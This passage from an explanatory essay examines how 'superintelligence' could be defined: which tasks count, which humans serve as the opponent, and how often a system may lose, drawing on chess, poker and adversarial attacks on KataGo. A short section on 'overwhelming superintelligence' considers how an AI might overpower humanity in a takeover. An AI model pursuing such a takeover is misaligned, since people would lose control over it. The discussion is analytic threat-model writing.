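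For example, suppose a program is given three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. Whichever three it is given, two of the 16 possible four-digit sequences fit them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. A program that predicts 0 after 000 is right about 0000 and wrong about 0001. If all 16 sequences count equally, every method of prediction, including tossing a coin, is right half the time.

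*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general version. If each question has *k* possible answers and every way of answering all the questions is equally likely, then seeing the answers to some questions doesn't help predict the answer to a new one, because each possible answer still has a probability of 1/*k*.

This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, the first of which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a stronger version, in which every learning algorithm makes any given level of error in equally many situations. In that version, no method is steadier than another or does better in more cases.

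If a definition of superintelligence used this average, no system would qualify, because every system would tie with a program that guesses at random. Some people think the theorem rules out general intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, and doesn't claim that it describes the world.

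There is also good reason to think that real problems are different. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that search for the best option, such as the highest point on a map. These algorithms all perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is "closed under permutation". A set of maps meets this condition if it includes every rearrangement of the heights on each map. On most of those maps, a climber could not use the height of one point to guess the heights nearby. In real landscapes, nearby points tend to have similar heights, and Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

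*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theorem to argue for a narrower conclusion, that any notion of general learning depends on a choice of tasks and their probabilities. This seems right, and it also applies to superintelligence. Someone who claims that a machine is better than people "on average" has assumed weights for the tasks, even if they don't state them.

### Had AI already passed humans in 2020?

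*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that AI was already smarter than any human if we use Legg's definition of intelligence and average over all possible problems. One person can learn only a small number of subjects and can't simply copy skills from other people, whereas the machines of 2020 could between them translate hundreds of languages, win most games, make art and write poetry. Yampolskiy says a single agent with all these abilities would outperform any person on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This claim is a useful test of whether such averages capture what people mean by "superintelligence".

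Nobody had built such an agent in 2020, so this is a claim about what existing programs could have done together. It also depends on which average Yampolskiy means. If every problem counts equally, the machine and the human tie, by the no-free-lunch theorem. Yampolskiy replies that the theorem wouldn't apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms, but it would, because a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. Wolpert makes a similar point about cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms by testing them on data they haven't seen. It too can't be justified without some assumption about the problems.

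The claim could be true with Legg and Hutter's weights, but nobody has measured it. The best evidence for it is that people are bad at many tasks they rarely think about. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a device that randomly rearranges the million or so nerve fibres running from the eye to the brain. LeCun is sure that a person with this device would never learn to see properly, even if they had it from infancy. François Chollet points out that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of cities, but are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow.

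Even so, hardly anyone in 2020 would have called AI superintelligent. A definition under which it already was is more likely to be measuring something else than to have revealed something nearly everyone missed. Most possible problems are ones nobody has any reason to solve, so a machine could earn a high average by doing well on scrambled images and still be unable to run a shop.

Yampolskiy could fairly answer that ordinary usage is too narrow, since people notice only the tasks they can do. Some tasks that no human can do are plainly valuable, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether a patient smokes. This is a good argument for adding tasks that people would care about if they knew of them, but not for adding every task that a computer could generate.

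### Letting environments vote

Samuel Alexander's proposal goes back to counting wins but avoids circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. To compare agents A and B, Alexander treats environments as voters in an election. An environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward there, or for a tie if they earn the same. The result then depends on the rule for combining the votes.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, as there are here, only a dictatorship always gives a consistent ranking and meets two conditions. The first is that if all the voters prefer one candidate to another, the result must rank that candidate higher. The second is that the result for any two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. In a dictatorship, one voter decides the result, which for intelligence would mean judging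 every agent by a single environment. Alexander shows that this would be a poor test, because for any agent, another that ignores everything it observes and simply repeats the first agent's actions would get the same score in that environment.

With infinitely many environments, there is a way out. It uses an ultrafilter, which is a rule that labels every possible group of environments as either winning or losing. The labels have to satisfy four conditions:

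- The empty group is losing.
- If a group is winning, it stays winning when more environments join it.
- If two groups are both winning, the environments that belong to both also form a winning group.
- For every group, either it or the group of all the other environments is winning.

A is more intelligent than B if the environments where A earns more form a winning group. The third condition prevents circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A beats B in one winning group and B beats C in another, then A beats C wherever the two groups overlap. That overlap is also a winning group, so A is more intelligent than C. A 95% threshold doesn't have this property, because two groups that each contain 95% of tasks may have only 90% of all tasks in common.

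The same condition explains why the method fails for a finite list of tasks. If no single task in a list of 20 is a winning group by itself, the fourth condition makes every group of 19 winning. No task belongs to all 20 of these groups, so applying the third condition repeatedly would make the empty group winning, which the first condition forbids. One of the tasks must therefore be a dictator. This argument does not apply to an infinite list. An ultrafilter without a dictator is called "free".

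Under a free ultrafilter, winning in only a finite number of environments is never enough to make an agent count as more intelligent. An agent could therefore lose in a trillion environments, win in all the rest, and still count as the more intelligent one. This is almost the reverse of Legg and Hutter's measure, where a limited number of simple environments determines nearly all of an agent's score.

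Alexander's method ignores the size of a win. Earning 10,000 more reward than a rival in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart with rewards 10,000 times larger, so the size of a reward has no fixed meaning. This is a reasonable answer for abstract environments. But most definitions of superintelligence require it to "greatly" exceed humans, and a method that counts only wins can't express this.

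Suppose a system uses its first observation to choose between a chess program and a translation program, then behaves exactly like the chosen program for the rest of the task. Alexander proves that, under this method, any such system is exactly as intelligent as one of the two programs. If the environments in which it acts like the chess program form a winning group, it ties with the chess program. Otherwise, it ties with the translator. Yampolskiy's combination of many existing programs, if it chose among them in this way, would therefore be no more intelligent than the best of its parts. Most people would say that a system combining chess and translation was more capable than either program alone, so this result counts against the method.

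The comparison also can't be carried out in full, because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Some results are the same for every free ultrafilter, but others depend on which one is chosen. If A wins in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones, A ranks higher under some free ultrafilters and B under others. The method therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of reference machine with an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. Alexander accepts this, and suggests that different choices may measure different types of intelligence.

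Alexander wanted to prove general facts about intelligence, not to rank real systems. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses the voting method to prove theorems, because the Legg-Hutter formula was too unwieldy for them. The method treats every agent as a fixed rule that doesn't change from one environment to the next. People carry what they learn from one task to the next, so Alexander says the method isn't really appropriate for human intelligence.

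## Who the human opponent is

Whether a system beats humans at a task depends on which humans it is compared with. The best AI forecasters of 2026 predict real events, such as election results, better than most people. But a few professional forecasters outscored every AI program in a tournament that summer, and no AI has reliably outperformed the prices in markets where people bet on such events.

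### Five opponents at forecasting

The median adult is the easiest opponent. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about real events, includes forecasts by ordinary members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median public forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year as language models overtook it. The median of many forecasts is usually better than a typical member's, because individual errors partly cancel out, so a system that beats the median forecast almost certainly beats the median adult at forecasting.

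The best all-round forecaster is much harder to beat. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between AI programs and ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten ranked above every individual program. There may be better forecasters whom Metaculus didn't recruit.

The best specialist in each field is an even harder opponent, because a different person can answer each question, perhaps a meteorologist for hurricanes and an oil trader for oil prices. None of these contests used that opponent. ForecastBench's strongest human reference is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records across many subjects. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster describes the test as a comparison with the public and with generalists.

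For an organisation, the nearest evidence is the contest between a team of all ten Metaculus professionals and a team of the ten best programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck. (Ten people is a very small organisation, of course.)

The best stand-in for humanity as a whole is probably a market price, which combines the opinions of everyone willing to bet. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, most of which were presumably AI systems. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. Some of the traders behind these prices are probably programs, so the stand-in isn't purely human.

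| Reference intellect | Nearest test | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | median forecast by the public | wins |
| Best all-round person | best of ten professionals | loses |
| Best specialist in each field | none | unknown |
| Large organisation | team of ten professionals | about level |
| All of humanity | market prices | no reliable win |

These contests involved different AI systems, so the table shows only roughly how one system would fare. AI's results also don't get steadily worse down the table. AI lost to the best individuals but drew with the team, because the programs also competed as a team. Anyone who lets the human side pool its efforts has to decide whether the machine may do the same.

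The date when the humans were tested also matters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared new AI systems with superforecasters who had last made predictions for the institute in 2024. The two groups answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison grows less reliable over time.

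### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known by its subtitle, "Levels of AGI", rate systems by the share of people they outperform. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is about as capable as a person across most tasks.)

| Level | Performance required | Example at a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
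| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

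Morris and colleagues rank the calculator at the bottom because they don't consider it AI, even though it is far better than people at arithmetic. They would presumably put cruise control there too.

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill. In the paper's example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes a large difference for rare skills. Suppose one adult in 5,000 is a radiologist, and a program reads X-rays better than half of the radiologists and all other adults. It outperforms 99.99% of adults but only just reaches "Competent".

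A general system is assigned a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't give an exact share, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people also do better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead.

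The "Competent" level is more demanding than it sounds. A general system at that level would be as good as an ordinary accountant at accounting, an ordinary translator at translation and an ordinary lawyer at law, and no single person is that good at all of these.

Other proposals use a less specialised opponent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with "a well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, tested under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. A system could beat nearly everyone in that sample at diagnosing illness and still be worse than most doctors.

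### What "100% of humans" requires

Morris and colleagues call a system superhuman at a task if it beats the best person in the world at it. AlphaFold qualifies because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. They call a general system artificial superintelligence if it does a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match". Its opponent is therefore the best specialist in each field, as it was for Good.

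A sample of people can't show that a system has reached this level. If a machine beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, up to 0.3% of the population could still be better, by the usual 95% confidence bound. Among a million people with the skill, that is 3,000. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that it is hard to say how uncertain an estimate of the maximum is. Chess has rankings and championships that identify whom the machine has to beat, but tax law has no world championship.

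Whether a program beats 100% of humans also depends on who is alive and working. If only one radiologist still outperforms a program and that radiologist retires, the program becomes superhuman by this standard without having improved.

Skills that people lack entirely count as wins under this definition, just as a bat would count as superhuman at echolocation. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and would automatically outperform humans at these tasks.

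Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human may use tools, including AI. In their example, someone testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough should probably compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. If the human driver in a comparison may use cruise control, a cruise controller can't beat that driver even at holding a steady speed, unless the driver interferes with it.

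### What people can do together

An organisation can be far better than any of its members at some tasks and no better at others. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* attributes the difference to whether people can divide up the work. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the world Go champion in 2010, it would have done little better than its strongest player, and lost. According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

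Chess matches between a champion and a crowd give some evidence. Kasparov beat "the World" in a well-known internet game, and Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 Magnus Carlsen only drew with more than 143,000. The crowd nearly lost on move five, when 35% voted for a move that would have given away a piece, and a better move won by only 700 votes (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The crowd also had five coaches, one of them a grandmaster, so it wasn't just a large group of amateurs.

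In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model of a group that collects ideas and keeps the best one. He assumes that the quality of one person's idea is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The expected quality of the best idea is then as follows.

| People | Best idea, on average |
|---|---|
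| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

(Miles's own simulation gave smaller gains, about 125 for 100 people, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10.)

Whether a machine beats its human opponent can depend on how many people it is compared with. If a machine's ideas always had a quality of 150, one person would beat it less than 1% of the time. A hundred people would be about level with it, a thousand would usually beat it, and humanity as a whole would be far ahead.

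The model overestimates large groups, as Miles points out, because people tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a commentator took one of the program's strongest moves for a mistake. A committee of human players would probably have rejected the move even if someone had proposed it. Groups also react no faster than individuals.

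### Ten thousand experts with the technology of 2010

For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and culture of 2010. They compare a group of this size to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. Even 10,000 people would put in 100,000 person-years of work, and the machine should match the result in about a year or less.

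They mean the best that such a group could achieve, whether through its strongest member or a team of the ideal size. In Arbital's example of a Go-playing company, the machine therefore has to beat the company's champion if a committee would play worse than the champion alone.

Genewein and colleagues limit the human side to the technology of 2010 because human performance improves with better tools and textbooks. Without a limit on technology, the human side could win by building a superintelligence and having it do the task, and no machine could be shown to outperform that opponent. They think that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

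The date leaves open whether the group may use what it invents along the way. Researchers who started with roughly the technology of 2010 built AlphaGo within six years. If the hypothetical experts may do the same, the superintelligence has to beat AlphaGo or something better at Go, not just the best human player. But it seems odd to forbid the group from using its own inventions when it has ten years to do research.

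Nobody can run this test, because it would require assembling the experts and making them forget everything since 2010. Someone could compare a machine's output with what real research fields achieved in the decade after 2010, but those fields were not perfectly coordinated and weren't all working on one problem. The benchmark is more useful as a description of how far the machine should exceed individual humans.

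Genewein and colleagues rejected the stricter "human obsolescence" definition, which would not have needed a date because it depends only on whether human help still adds anything. But people might keep adding something for a long time by using their own AI tools.

### Beating anyone and beating everyone

A machine can be better than every individual human and still be much weaker than people acting together. Some people who worry about an AI takeover use the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine that could outthink humanity as a whole. They consider a machine that is only somewhat smarter than the best humans much less dangerous, at least while people watch it closely and it can't build something stronger.

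One objection is that a machine's ability to overwhelm humanity depends partly on humanity's defences. The same machine might succeed if computer security is poor and fail if it is good, so "overwhelming" isn't purely a measure of intelligence. This seems right, though it may not bother someone who is mainly concerned about a takeover.

Humanity also rarely acts together. In a real conflict, the machine would face only the people who noticed the danger in time and coordinated, who could be a small fraction of eight billion. Some conquerors have taken over large parts of the world without being smarter than everyone they defeated. A machine might therefore win such a conflict while falling far short of the "all of humanity" standard.

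The number of copies also matters. One copy of a program may be only slightly better than a good engineer, but its owner might run a million. If the copies coordinate well, it makes more sense to compare them as a group with a human organisation than to compare one copy with an engineer. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

### What a win costs

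A machine can beat people at a task and still be a very inefficient way to do it. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Paid online workers average about 64%. The model tried each puzzle 1,024 times and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, whereas a person could do one for about $5.

o3 did better than a typical person on these puzzles, but $3,000 would have paid 600 people to work on each one, and a group that size would presumably score much higher than 64%. Giving both sides the same budget therefore changes the reference intellect from an individual to a crowd.

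It is clearer to report strength and cost separately. A system that beats everyone alive could be worth having for a very important problem, such as designing a vaccine, even if it is enormously expensive, while one that is only slightly better than the average person but almost free could affect far more people's jobs.

Costs also change quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the price falls tenfold each year, a puzzle that costs $3,000 to solve now will cost $3 in three years, less than the person charges. The machine would then meet a definition that requires it to win at a human price, even though its score had not changed.

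### Whether humans are the right yardstick

All these opponents are human, and some researchers think that is a mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists at what evolution needed from them, and fail to notice how narrow this is. They ask of Carlsen, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" and answer that he clearly isn't compared with the best computers. Writing a program that plays much better than he does isn't particularly difficult today, and people think he is good at chess because humans in general are bad at it.

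Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to the claim that human intelligence isn't general, saying that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The dispute is therefore mostly about the word "general". Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about that, it doesn't show that "better than humans" is a bad standard for "super".

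Calling a system "super" means comparing it with something, and it's hard to find a standard that doesn't depend on other players. A chess rating only predicts results against other rated players. Perfect play would be an absolute standard, but nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows how far the best programs fall short of it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes a similar point about forecasting: scores mean little until they are compared with those of groups whose abilities people already have a feel for, such as the average member of the public or CIA analysts. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids human opponents, but someone still has to choose its weights.

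Goldfeder and colleagues still compare AI with humans. Their proposed goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and that can also fill in the gaps where humans are incapable. The second part extends the task set beyond human abilities, which seems sensible, but humans remain the standard in the first part.

Humans are also the right reference for questions about human power. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, complains that "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities, and Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds that people differ too much for a single human level to exist. Yet Aguirre still describes superintelligence by its potential to displace companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. To judge whether people could keep control of a machine, we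 have to compare it with the people and institutions that would try. The machine could be far from perfect at persuasion and strategy and still be much better at both than any of them.

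## How often a system may lose at a single task

Someone who has chosen a task and an opponent still has to decide how often the machine may lose. Games are the best place to study this because people have played against programs for decades and usually recorded the results.

### One loss in a hundred games

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will take, with a draw counting as half a point. If A's rating is *R*ₐ and B's is *R*ᵦ, then

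A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The expected score never reaches 1, however large the lead.

The score in an early match was almost exactly the first of these figures. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, the grandmaster took 4 of the 44 points, with one win and six draws. The program, Leela, therefore scored 40/44, or 0.91.

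Small chances of losing add up over many games. If a machine has a 1% chance of losing each game, its chance of playing 100 games without a loss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It is therefore about 63% likely to lose at least once.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Chance of at least one loss in 100 games, if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 63% |
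| 1,200 | 0.999 | 10% |

Requiring a machine never to lose a single game seems a strange standard of intelligence, because the machine would become less likely to meet it the more games it played, even if its skill stayed the same.

Many real chess games end in draws, and the formula combines draws and losses into one score. An expected score of 0.99 could mean one loss in 100 games, or two draws and no losses. The never-lose standard allows ties, so only the second record would meet it.

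A system that has lost no games in testing may still lose occasionally. A tester would need roughly 300 games without a loss to rule out a 1% loss rate with the usual 95% confidence.

### Chess with a piece missing

The best chess programs now beat people so reliably that ordinary games barely show how far ahead they are. Leela's developers have made the contest close again by having versions of the program start without a piece, which chess players call giving odds.

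Most of the results below come from three Leela Chess Zero reports, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The two results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, come from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Human side | What Leela gives up | Time for each human player | Leela's share of the points |
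|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | a knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% of 18 |
| Nakamura | a knight | a few minutes | 88% of 16 |
| Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% of 14 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | a rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 |
| Club players and masters in Jerusalem | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 |
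| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | its queen, for one of Xiong's knights | mostly 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% of 34 |

Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this speed, and nobody else managed an even score. The next best, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25.

The Elo formula can also be used to calculate a rating from results. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 out of 31 points, or 0.71, which implies a rating lead of 155 points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it played at about 2321 while missing a rook. At the faster speed, the same calculation against the top grandmasters gives a rating of 2909.

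That is a difference of almost 600 points for the same handicap, mainly because people play much better when they have time to think. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who helps run the project, estimates that a player rated 2400 would break even with an extra rook in a slow game. If the formula holds for slow games, a typical top-50 grandmaster would score about 86% in them, compared with 25% in fast games. Any claim about how often a program wins therefore needs to include the time limit as well as the game.

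Xiong's victory doesn't show that Xiong is better than Leela at chess, because the handicap makes it a different task. But a handicap can help measure how much stronger a program is than its opponents when its win rate is already close to 100%. Two programs might both beat grandmasters 99% of the time from the normal starting position, while only one might still win if it started without a rook.

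### Hands, sessions and matches in poker

Luck plays a much larger part in poker, so even an excellent player loses many hands. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet all their chips at any time. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes a later program, Pluribus, that plays the six-player version. Each of Pluribus's opponents had won more than $1 million at poker.

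| Match | Hands | Average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 0.014 |

In the last match, two professionals each played half of the hands. Against one of them, Chris Ferguson, Pluribus won an average of 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player has to make at the start of each hand. The p-value was 0.107, meaning that a program that was only breaking even would have about an 11% chance of doing at least this well, so luck could easily explain Pluribus's lead over Ferguson.

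In Pluribus's match against five professionals, the result of a single hand typically varied by about 2.5 big blinds, or some fifty times the program's average win per hand. This estimate is derived from the match's standard error of 0.025 big blinds per hand.

If Pluribus's true edge was 48 thousandths, it would be ahead about 58% of the time after 100 hands, 73% after 1,000 hands, and 97% after 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm had removed part of the luck with a statistical correction, so in actual chips the figures for 100 and 1,000 hands would be closer to 50%.

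Whether Pluribus "lost" to the professionals therefore depends on what counts as one contest. It lost many hands, and probably some long stretches of play, but it lost neither match. A definition that lets a superintelligence lose "rarely" should state whether it means hands, evenings or matches, because a sceptic could otherwise choose a unit short enough for the machine to lose often.

Game theory has a version of "never loses" that allows for luck. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, and neither side has a built-in advantage, a Nash equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy is to choose each move with equal probability. It loses a third of all rounds on average, but no opponent can expect to win more rounds than they lose.

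This guarantee doesn't extend to six players, so Pluribus might have had a weakness that the professionals could learn to exploit. They had a fair chance to find one, because Pluribus never adapted to its opponents and every player kept the same alias for all 12 days, which let players study each other's habits. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady, which suggests that nobody found one.

Programs for two computer games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, did less well. They beat top players at first, but Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat them with experience, and suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods don't guarantee an equilibrium strategy.

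### How an amateur beat KataGo

AI seemed unbeatable at Go. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol called AI an "entity that cannot be defeated" (*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023). KataGo, a free program that many players use for practice, is stronger than AlphaGo was.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by repeatedly playing fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but had no direct access to the network's weights.

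The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, which worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second attacker. It steered games towards positions where KataGo had a large ring of connected stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged, and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

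This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker is bad at Go in general. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but human amateurs beat the attacker. Counting wins over several tasks can produce the same kind of circle, but this one occurs within a single task.

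People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and repeated its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

The program's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. To judge a group's safety, it has to count the empty points next to the group. This works for a branching chain of stones, but around a ring it may count the same points repeatedly. Wu estimated that large rings come up in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training did little to push KataGo towards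 a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

### Attempts to repair it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to include examples of the dangerous positions in KataGo's training, which its developers had already done. The second was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

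All three lost to newly trained attackers. The table includes one more result for the first defence, taken from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
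| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result counts against one part of Wu's explanation, that the type of network is responsible, but is consistent with the other part, that rings are too rare in ordinary play for a program to learn about them. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only copies of itself and so rarely faces an unfamiliar plan.

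The defences did some good. Protecting a program against one fixed attacker was easy, and after training on examples KataGo never lost to the original one. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, its win rate rose from zero to 92%. Searching more also generally helped the defending program. The attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, although another attacker did much better at high settings.

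Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find the differences subtle and each version about as easy to defend against as the last. The programs treated them almost as new problems, which suggests that they had learned particular shapes rather than the general idea.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, played a three-game match against it in July 2026. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, describes the second game, which Shin won by four and a half points after starting with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. He had lost the first game heavily with the same advantage. Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns.

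Shin went on to win the match. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, which makes it sound as if the machine no longer plays better than humans. The result is more like Xiong's victory over Leela when the engine played without its queen.

So the world's best player needed a two-stone handicap to have a chance against KataGo, while an amateur who knew about the weakness could give the program a nine-stone handicap and still win. The comparison is rough because the two faced different versions under different conditions, but better conditions could hardly explain a gap that large.

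### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The LessWrong post that Wu commented on argues that Go programs probably aren't superhuman, because strong human players can reliably beat the best of them. Its original title was *Go has been un-solved*, but the author changed it after readers complained that a "solved" game is one whose perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go.

One commenter still found the framing misleading, arguing that the real winner was another program. That program had discovered the strategy through a search that used a good fraction of KataGo's own training budget, and people had only carried it out.

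The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If someone beat Magnus Carlsen with an opening idea that a computer had found, we would still say that the person beat Carlsen. The commenter then imagined a player who queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and doubted that the player would deserve the credit. The author answered that nobody can memorise a response to every position, so the computer has to supply a general idea and the player has to understand it well enough to apply it in new positions, which is much of chess skill.

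The author has the stronger argument about Pelrine, because Pelrine learned a method from game records and applied it alone, against opponents who were choosing their own moves. The commenter's point works better as a description of how hard the weakness was to find. People had used KataGo for years without noticing it, and they might still not know about it without the attacking program.

The researchers have adopted more careful wording. Adam Gleave, who led the attack project, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had started using the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". These phrases fit the evidence well and resolve most of the disagreement, because the sceptical post does not deny that KataGo beats professionals who play normally.

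An informal scheme from another LessWrong discussion divides game programs into four stages:

1. The program is worse than the best humans.
2. It beats them in normal play.
3. People find unusual tactics that beat it.
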